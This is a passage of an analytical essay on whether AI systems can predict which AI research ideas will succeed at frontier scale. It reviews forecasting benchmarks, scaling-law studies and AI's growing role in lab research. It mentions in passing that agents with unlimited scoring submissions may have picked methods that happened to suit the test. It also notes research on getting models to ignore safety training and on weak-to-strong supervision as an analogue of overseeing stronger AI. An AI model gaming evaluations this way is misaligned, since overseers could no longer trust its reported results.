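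Wen and colleagues showed models each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Under this rule, flipping a coin each time would score 25%, while picking at random once and keeping that choice would score 50%. They describe models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, as no better than random guessing, but whether that is true depends on which kind of guessing is the baseline. GPT-4.1's 52% could come from a model with no skill, or from one that is right 72% of the time in each order but often changes its answer when the order changes.

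*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses the same rule and treats 25% as chance. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, got 77.1% of 869 test pairs right, while GPT-5, without fine-tuning, got 61.1%. But the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the fine-tuned model could learn from ideas newer than the ones it had to judge. On 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later in fields other than language processing, both models got 46%. The best version of the fine-tuned model, trained to reason before answering, got 49% on those pairs and 67% on the pairs from Wen and colleagues. That version often gave superficial reasons, such as an idea being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates and recency would not help a lab choose among brand-new designs.

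Neither dataset records how much compute the experiments used. Many of the ideas, such as methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, don't require pretraining. The pairs in the first study come from within single papers, where the paper's own method usually wins, so a system could score well by recognising which idea was new. Wen and colleagues found evidence against this explanation, because accuracy hardly changed when the older idea had won. Their system also scored 63.6% on a set of unpublished research projects.

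### Predicting how much a change will help

A lab needs to know the size of an improvement as well as its direction. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three AI models propose and make 288 changes to solutions for eight small machine-learning competitions. Half were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models with no special training then predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change.

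Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the actual results. Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea it ranked highest would yield √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13, so picking its top-ranked idea would yield 36%. Current models therefore have some of this skill without fine-tuning, but it varies a lot by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for identifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

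All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Cautious predictions are sensible when most changes do little, but a lab relying on them would undervalue the rare change that matters most. The study ran each change only once, for at most 15 minutes, so some of the apparent errors are noise in the results.

*TasteVal* tests whether a model can plan a whole series of experiments. The model proposes the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for all models and human experts, runs the experiments on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The study recruited 24 human experts to do the same eight tasks under the same conditions. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

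In the study, models also predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation would allow.

These results may not carry over to large runs, for reasons other than size. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A researcher who can't repeat a frontier-scale run needs to have learned from smaller runs how large a difference noise can produce. The tasks also had a clear score to aim for. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

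Small pilot experiments can make predictions more useful. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a model that chooses which of an agent's proposed solutions to run. The agent's average score on a research benchmark rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run pilot experiments before choosing.

### What records of past experiments add

If the argument from volume is right, AI systems should get better at predicting research outcomes as they see more results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* gives the best evidence for this. In each of nine research settings, the researchers made many changes to one reference recipe and recorded how much each change helped. They then gave Opus 5 some of these records to read and asked it to predict the effects of changes it had not seen. They scored its predictions by rank correlation,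 which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if it is random.

| Records given to the model | Settings tested | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same setting | 5 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| From other settings | 5 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The two rows cover different sets of changes, so their starting scores differ. In the second row, the researchers removed each test change and its near-duplicates from the records, so the model could not look up what the same change had done elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for the gain included zero in two of the five settings.

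Better predictions also led to better choices. When the model picked three changes out of 16, giving it records from the same setting reduced the gain lost from missing the best change by an average of 58%, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%. Having records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with records scored higher (0.64) than the strongest without them (0.62).

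A case from Nanochat, a small language-model recipe, shows why a predictor needs to understand the setting as well as count past successes. Nanochat already used an optimizer called Muon, and the researchers proposed a variant of it. A simple predictor looked up the most similar changes in other settings and, because most of them had helped, predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of loss). The change made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted that it would make the model worse by 0.035 without seeing any records, presumably because it took the existing recipe into account. Over all the changes tested on Nanochat, the simple predictor's rank correlation with the actual results was −0.17, while Opus 5 with records from other settings reached 0.71.

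A change in scale could mislead a predictor in the same way. The study can't show whether records from other settings help prevent this, because all of its pretraining models were of similar size, between 100 million and 190 million parameters. Two settings used the same codebase, one at 100 million parameters and the other at 190 million. For the larger one, adding records from the other four settings raised the rank correlation from 0.72 to 0.78, a gain small enough to be chance, while the average error rose slightly.

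#### Forecasting a run already under way

In a related test, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 language models the first 20% of the curve from each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Forecasts were scored on a scale where repeating the last value earned 0 and a perfect forecast earned 1. On pretraining loss, the best model scored 0.70, barely ahead of the best curve-fitting method at 0.66. On reinforcement-learning rewards, which are much noisier, it scored 0.43, against 0.13 for curve fitting. Showing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three complete related runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39%, while letting models run code and search the literature helped little.

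The most striking result comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained 72 models with 124 million parameters, half of them with a code change that stopped updates to the token embeddings after the first 20% of training. Two language models read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would do worse in all 36 pairs. But every pair tested the same change, so the 36 correct predictions reflect only one good judgment.

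Forecasts from partial runs could save compute in small experiments. In ten groups of pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run per group to continue, and the chosen runs' final loss was on average almost as low as the best in their group. A lab can't use this method to choose a frontier-scale design, because training five designs to 20% would use as much compute as one complete run.

### Agreeing with experts

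Some research proposals will have no outcome to predict any time soon, if ever. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well models judge AI safety proposals by comparing their judgments with those of experienced researchers. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality.

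The team estimates that other researchers would agree with these labels about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. However, its accuracy rose when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

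These models might still be able to predict which experiments will work. The labels are the researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. In the study by Wen and colleagues, panels of specialists did no better than chance at predicting real results, so a model could disagree with experts and still be right. Some of the disagreement came from clear mistakes, though. Models often changed their answer when the order of the proposals changed, and gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it.

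In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored proposals by their similarity to papers published later, a different substitute for outcomes. This rewards a model for anticipating what researchers will work on, which is useful, but a popular direction can still fail.

### A method that worked on small models

Anthropic has tried to apply one method that AI agents discovered on small models to a production model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the 2026 project, in which the agents looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. This resembles the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and each training run took less than two hours.

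The team measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(strong model trained by the method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60% and a strong model would reach 80% when trained on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel for five days recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but a second method worked only on mathematics. The agents could submit an unlimited number of solutions for scoring, so some of the 0.97 may come from selecting methods that happened to suit the test.

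The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had recovered 0.78 on the small models, estimates how often the weak model's labels are wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences. Its best version improved Sonnet 4's score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The team does not report trying the method that had recovered 0.97 on the small models.

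This is the kind of failure we would expect if the second premise is true, but it is only one case, and the data changed along with the model. The team found that Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. It suspected that it had measured them badly by asking the model for a one-token choice between two answers, and it had not yet tried better ways. A fix might therefore exist, and the best method might have worked. Still, the agents had found their methods by running many short experiments, which they could not have done with a model as expensive as Sonnet 4. The team could not tell from this method's high score on the small models that it would need more work on the larger one.

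### Testing judgment across scales

The table estimates the compute behind several of these tests, assuming H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed.

| Test | Experiment | Approximate operations | Fraction of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 15 minutes on one chip | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1/3,000,000,000 |
| *TasteVal* | 40 chip-hours for a whole series | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/17,000,000 |
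| *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, pretraining | 117 chip-hours per record in the most expensive setting | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1/6,000,000 |
| *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, reinforcement learning on code | 407 chip-hours per record | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1/1,700,000 |

Small experiments would be enough to train a predictor if what it learned from them carried over to much larger runs. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) come closest to testing this in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*. They fine-tuned a language model on the settings and final losses of 3,225 runs with fewer than 430 million parameters. They tested it on 1,109 runs with up to 1.2 billion parameters and up to ten times the compute of any run in the training set.

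On the larger runs, the language model's average error was 0.017 in one dataset and 0.022 in the other, compared with 0.024 and 0.044 for an ordinary scaling law fitted using only model size and data. The language model's errors on these runs were about 50% larger than on small runs it had not seen in the first dataset, and more than twice as large in the second. It also tended to recommend learning rates that were too high for the largest models, probably because higher rates work better for small models.

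This is encouraging evidence that knowledge from small runs carries over to runs ten times larger. But the predictor judged new combinations of mostly familiar kinds of settings, such as learning rate, batch size and optimizer. Zhang and colleagues don't expect it to extrapolate to a new architecture or dataset. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the same kind of predictor, its skill score was 0.79 if the training data included runs from the same group of experiments and 0.28 if it did not. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains AI agents on low-compute experiments to choose settings for high-compute ones, using outcomes from over a million GPU-hours of experiments. It too is about configuring experiments, rather than predicting whether an unfamiliar idea will work.

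No published study appears to have trained a predictor only on small runs and tested whether it could rank new research ideas in runs a thousand times larger. A lab could do this as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred unpublished changes to a pretraining recipe. They need to be unpublished because a language model may have read how well-known methods performed in large runs.
2. Train a model with each change at several sizes, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per run, and then once with 10²² operations.
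3. Give the AI system only the records below the cutoff and ask which of two changes reached the lower loss at 10²².
4. Fit a scaling law to the same small runs and use it to answer the same questions.
5. Repeat the test with cutoffs of 10²⁰ and 10²¹, to see how the AI system's advantage depends on the gap.

The fourth step matters because a system that only copied the ranking from small runs could still be right most of the time. The scaling law should also be as good as possible. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) offers a formula that predicted loss at up to 1,000 times the compute used to fit it, more accurately than the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. It accounts for model size, batch size and the number of training steps, so a lab would have to fit it separately for each change. Forecasts of ability may become unreliable over smaller gaps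 in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that predictions of success rates on one benchmark were useful only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. A thousandfold gap would therefore test the AI system where judgment could add something to extrapolation.

The useful cases are those where the two methods disagree. Suppose they disagree on one pair in five, and the AI system is right in 70% of those. By the earlier calculation for checking a judge, the lab needs about 37 disagreements, which takes about 185 pairs. If no run appears in more than one pair, that means 370 runs of 10²² operations each. At the price per operation used earlier for the largest run, each costs about $25,000, so the total is about $9 million, or 0.4% of the cost of the largest run.

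If the AI system kept its advantage as the gap grew from tenfold to a thousandfold, the third premise would be much weaker for pretraining decisions. If the advantage disappeared, a lab would have little reason to trust the system's judgment about full-size runs, however many small experiments it had learned from. Even if the advantage held, a run of 10²⁷ operations would use 100,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the proposed test. A lab could cover part of that difference by adding results from its own near-frontier experiments, each of which uses a thousand times as much compute as the test's largest runs.

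## Whether AI systems face the same shortage as humans

A predictor trained only on small runs might fail at frontier scale and still be no worse than the people it works with, who also have few frontier-scale outcomes to learn from. The fourth premise is that AI systems have no other source of such outcomes. To test it, we have to compare how much people and AI systems could learn from the same few frontier-scale runs.

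### What neither learner has

An AI system inside a lab has the same number of frontier-scale runs to study as the lab's human researchers, about three a year if five labs share GovAI's total equally. Each run also combines many changes. Teams do this deliberately to save compute, according to Amplify Partners, an investment firm that has asked many AI researchers what slows them down. An AI system that designed the run would face the same trade-off between saving compute and learning what each change did.

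Secrecy also affects both humans and AI systems. An AI system at another lab can't learn from the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Labs may also try to keep their models' research skills from competitors. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced safeguards that, without notifying the user, made the model less effective at tasks such as building pretraining pipelines. It reversed the policy after researchers objected (Willison, 2026).

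An AI system could still develop better judgment than people by seeing more outcomes of other kinds, learning more from each outcome, or reasoning long enough to make up for weaker intuitions.

### Reading every log

The strongest reason to think AI systems face less of a shortage than humans is that one system can read the records of every run its lab has done. Training GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people, and each probably knew only part of what happened. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies and asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced every employee. Interviewees said that AI systems could review the entire research literature, and that a company of AI workers might avoid the communication problems of human companies, where executives can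 hold up the flow of information.

One interviewee thought that past experiments give only limited guidance about what to try next. For design decisions, one reason to agree is that complete logs of 15 frontier-scale runs, each with ten changes, would contain only 15 final results for 150 changes.

The logs may also be poor. According to Amplify Partners, most developers don't document failures, and detailed profiling slows long runs so much that most teams do without it. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), based on interviews with eight AI researchers, reports that the know-how for spreading training over many machines is also little documented, though it is vital at large compute budgets. AI agents could keep better records. One of Forethought's interviewees expected them to log every experiment, including why they ran it and what they learned.

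Complete logs help most when something breaks, because the cause often leaves a trace in them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally have taken a person two or three days.

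People can learn about training runs from sources that an AI system lacks. Researchers routinely tell Amplify Partners that 30% to 80% of training runs fail because the software and hardware are fragile, so some knowledge of failures spreads by conversation even if nobody writes it down. Researchers also change jobs, and one who has spent two years at each of two labs may have seen about 12 frontier-scale runs from the inside, six at each. Four years of one lab's records would also give an AI system about 12 runs, but they would probably resemble each other more, since each lab tends to build on its own earlier designs. Confidentiality limits what the researcher can repeat, but they can still use the judgment they gained. A lab could recover some of this knowledge by having its AI system interview the staff, though people often can't explain why a design looks wrong to them.

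### Running more experiments

AI systems can also produce new outcomes. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August 2026. Forethought's interviewees said that small experiments are usually limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, so faster coding would make many more of them possible.

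Larger experiments depend on chips. One interviewee said in 2024 that experiments were already waiting for compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labor and compute for experiments are about equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × compute)

With the same compute, four times as much labor doubles the rate of discovery, and ten times as much raises it 3.2-fold. Even this is optimistic for near-frontier experiments, because their number hardly depends on labor. A lab with enough compute for 150 such experiments can run only 150, whether ten people or 30,000 agents design them.

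Agents could waste fewer runs. If half of the 150 runs fail for technical reasons, the lab gets 75 usable results, and if agents cut the failure rate to 10%, it gets 135. The real improvement is probably smaller, since Forethought's interviewees said bugs delay large experiments only slightly because teams usually find them at smaller scales first.

Agents could also run smaller experiments, but the interviewees disagreed widely about how much this would help. One expected that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up a project's experiments by 5%, another by a factor of ten. The 5% estimate would make sense if researchers already use the smallest informative size. A tenfold speedup would require AI systems to recognize when a small run is enough, which itself takes research judgment.

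### Reasoning longer about the same evidence

If AI systems can't get results from many more large training runs, they might draw better conclusions from the results they have. Anthropic tested something close to this on 129 real research sessions in which a person had pursued an unproductive direction before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step.

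Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better step than the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, a few months later, did so 64% of the time. With 129 cases, the margin of error on the second figure is about 8 percentage points either way. Both models had the same information as the person, so the improvement came from making better use of it. But Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, and acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and AI judgment. The steps were also part of investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, where the rest of the session showed whether a suggestion made sense, and researchers don't have that check when they choose an architecture for a frontier-scale run.

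Reasoning can also extract only so much from a result. In the earlier example of a large run with ten equally uncertain changes, the best possible use of the result reduces the uncertainty about each change by about 5%, so a system that thinks about it for a year can't do better without other information. One of Forethought's interviewees similarly argued that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get at choosing experiments, and that many people are already good at it.

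Reasoning can add information if it explains why a change works, as it does for the memory saving from multi-query attention. When researchers understand a change this well, they don't need results from large training runs, so the scarcity of those runs doesn't matter. Most architecture changes have no such theory yet, so longer reasoning about them mainly produces more hypotheses to test.

### Learning how effects change with scale

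An AI system may not need many frontier-scale outcomes if it can learn a general rule about how effects change with size. It could study thousands of changes, each tested at several small sizes, and learn which kinds tend to gain value, lose value or stay the same as size increases. No person could keep that many results in mind. One of Forethought's interviewees expected AI to have "much better information and maybe better-calibrated intuitions" about what to try at large scale. Giving a model records of past experiments already improves its predictions at small sizes, and in this case the records would show how effects change with size.

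The objection is that nobody can check the rule at full size, where the lab needs it. All the curves end below that size, so the rule could be very accurate on thousands of held-out cases and still miss an effect that appears only at larger sizes. Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers serve as the reward. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. If it didn't, a rule learned only from models that weak would have predicted with high confidence that the method wouldn't improve stronger ones either.

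Interactions between changes could cause the same problem. Willison quotes Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown as saying, in videos the company made for investors before its stock-market listing, that each compute multiplier (an improvement that saves compute) has a positive effect on the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite in a model with 3.6 million parameters, where the gains overlapped. Brown was speaking to investors and may only have meant that gains multiply. But if improvements help each other in large models and overlap in tiny ones, a rule learned from tiny models would undervalue the combinations a lab should use.

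This is still the most promising of the four advantages, because its value grows with the number of scaling studies, which AI agents can increase. It also gives the lab a reason to reserve a few near-frontier experiments for testing the rule itself, even when the change being tested is not a serious candidate for the next model.

### How far AI takes part in decisions now

People still make most of the decisions about research direction at AI labs. Anthropic says people have the advantage for now in research taste, which includes choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It also thinks this judgment matters less than people assume. Major ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

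AI's share of AI research and development is growing quickly. According to Huamani, the share of Anthropic's model research and development led by Claude rose from 0% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs. However, they fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage when a trained model is in use. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

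Owen's interviewees expected roughly this order. They rated monitoring training runs as one of the easier tasks to automate and high-level planning as one of the harder ones. These figures don't measure who decides what goes into a frontier-scale run. A system could lead a quarter of all tasks without taking part in that decision, which may take very little of a lab's working time yet determine how billions of dollars are spent.

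Brown expects Claude to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself. If he is right, the system that finds an improvement may also have to argue for including it in the next large run, and the people deciding will need to know how far to trust its forecast. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. A shortage of large-run outcomes would be one such bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for it.

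### An advantage that shrinks with size

A made-up case shows where the two learners would differ. A lab has tested a new architecture against its current one at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations. The new one did better each time, with compute-equivalent gains of 1.40, 1.25 and 1.17. The lab has to decide whether to use it in a run of 10²⁷ operations.

Both learners should first check that the gain is really shrinking. If the lab had compared only losses, the gap would have narrowed even with a constant gain, because both designs' losses approach the same floor. By Microsoft AI's formula, a constant gain of 1.4 lowers total loss by 3.4% at 10²⁰ operations but by only 2.2% at 10²². Poor tuning could also produce a false trend, as it probably did in some of the optimizer studies. An AI system has a clear advantage in detecting poor tuning, since it can check every configuration in the logs.

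If the decline is real and follows a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, the new architecture will become worse than the old one well before full size. But the three results fit almost as well with a decline that levels off at a gain of about 1.08.

| Compute | Gain if the decline continues | Gain if it levels off | Cost of testing both designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.06 | 1.13 | $0.5 million |
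| 10²⁴ | 0.97 | 1.10 | $5 million |
| 10²⁵ | 0.89 | 1.09 | $50 million |
| 10²⁷ | 0.74 | 1.08 | $5 billion |

On a run costing $2.5 billion, a gain of 1.08 is worth about $210 million, while a gain of 0.74 wastes about $650 million. Without further tests, the lab should adopt the new architecture only if it is at least 76% sure that the gain levels off.

An experienced researcher might remember five earlier changes whose gains shrank like this, including three whose gains leveled off at the next size. That suggests a 60% chance of leveling off, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The researcher might also have heard that another lab abandoned a similar design, or suspect that the architecture builds in structure that larger models learn by themselves, in which case the gains should keep shrinking. An AI system might find 200 such changes in the lab's records, including 120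 whose gains leveled off. Its estimate is also 60%, but with a standard error of 3.5 points.

The AI system's figure is much more precise, but it only describes what happened between one small model size and the next. Few if any of the 200 changes got a controlled comparison at 10²⁵, and none did at 10²⁷. The standard error doesn't account for the possibility that large models behave differently, and neither learner has the data to estimate that.

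For this decision, the extra precision may not matter. If a $50 million test at 10²⁵ reliably shows which trend is right, it is worth doing whenever the chance of leveling off is between about 24% and 92%, so the researcher and the AI system would both recommend it. They could start with a test at 10²⁴ for a tenth of the cost. The two trends imply losses about 0.5% apart at that scale, compared with 0.6% at 10²⁵, so either test would need careful tuning to detect the difference.

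Better estimates matter more when the lab has 500 candidate changes and enough compute to test 75 pairs. The AI system could choose those 75 pairs far better than someone working from memory, and its advantage would grow with every new record. The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means AI systems can't do better than people on decisions about large runs. They can choose better candidates for the last test the lab has compute for, and use more relevant cases to interpret the result.

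After that test, AI systems face the same shortage as humans. If the new architecture has a gain of 1.09 at 10²⁵, the researcher and the AI system both have to assume the trend continues over the last hundredfold increase in compute. The lab will then probably train its large model with the new architecture and several other changes at once. If the model turns out well, neither will know whether the architecture's gain at full size was 1.08 or 0.74.
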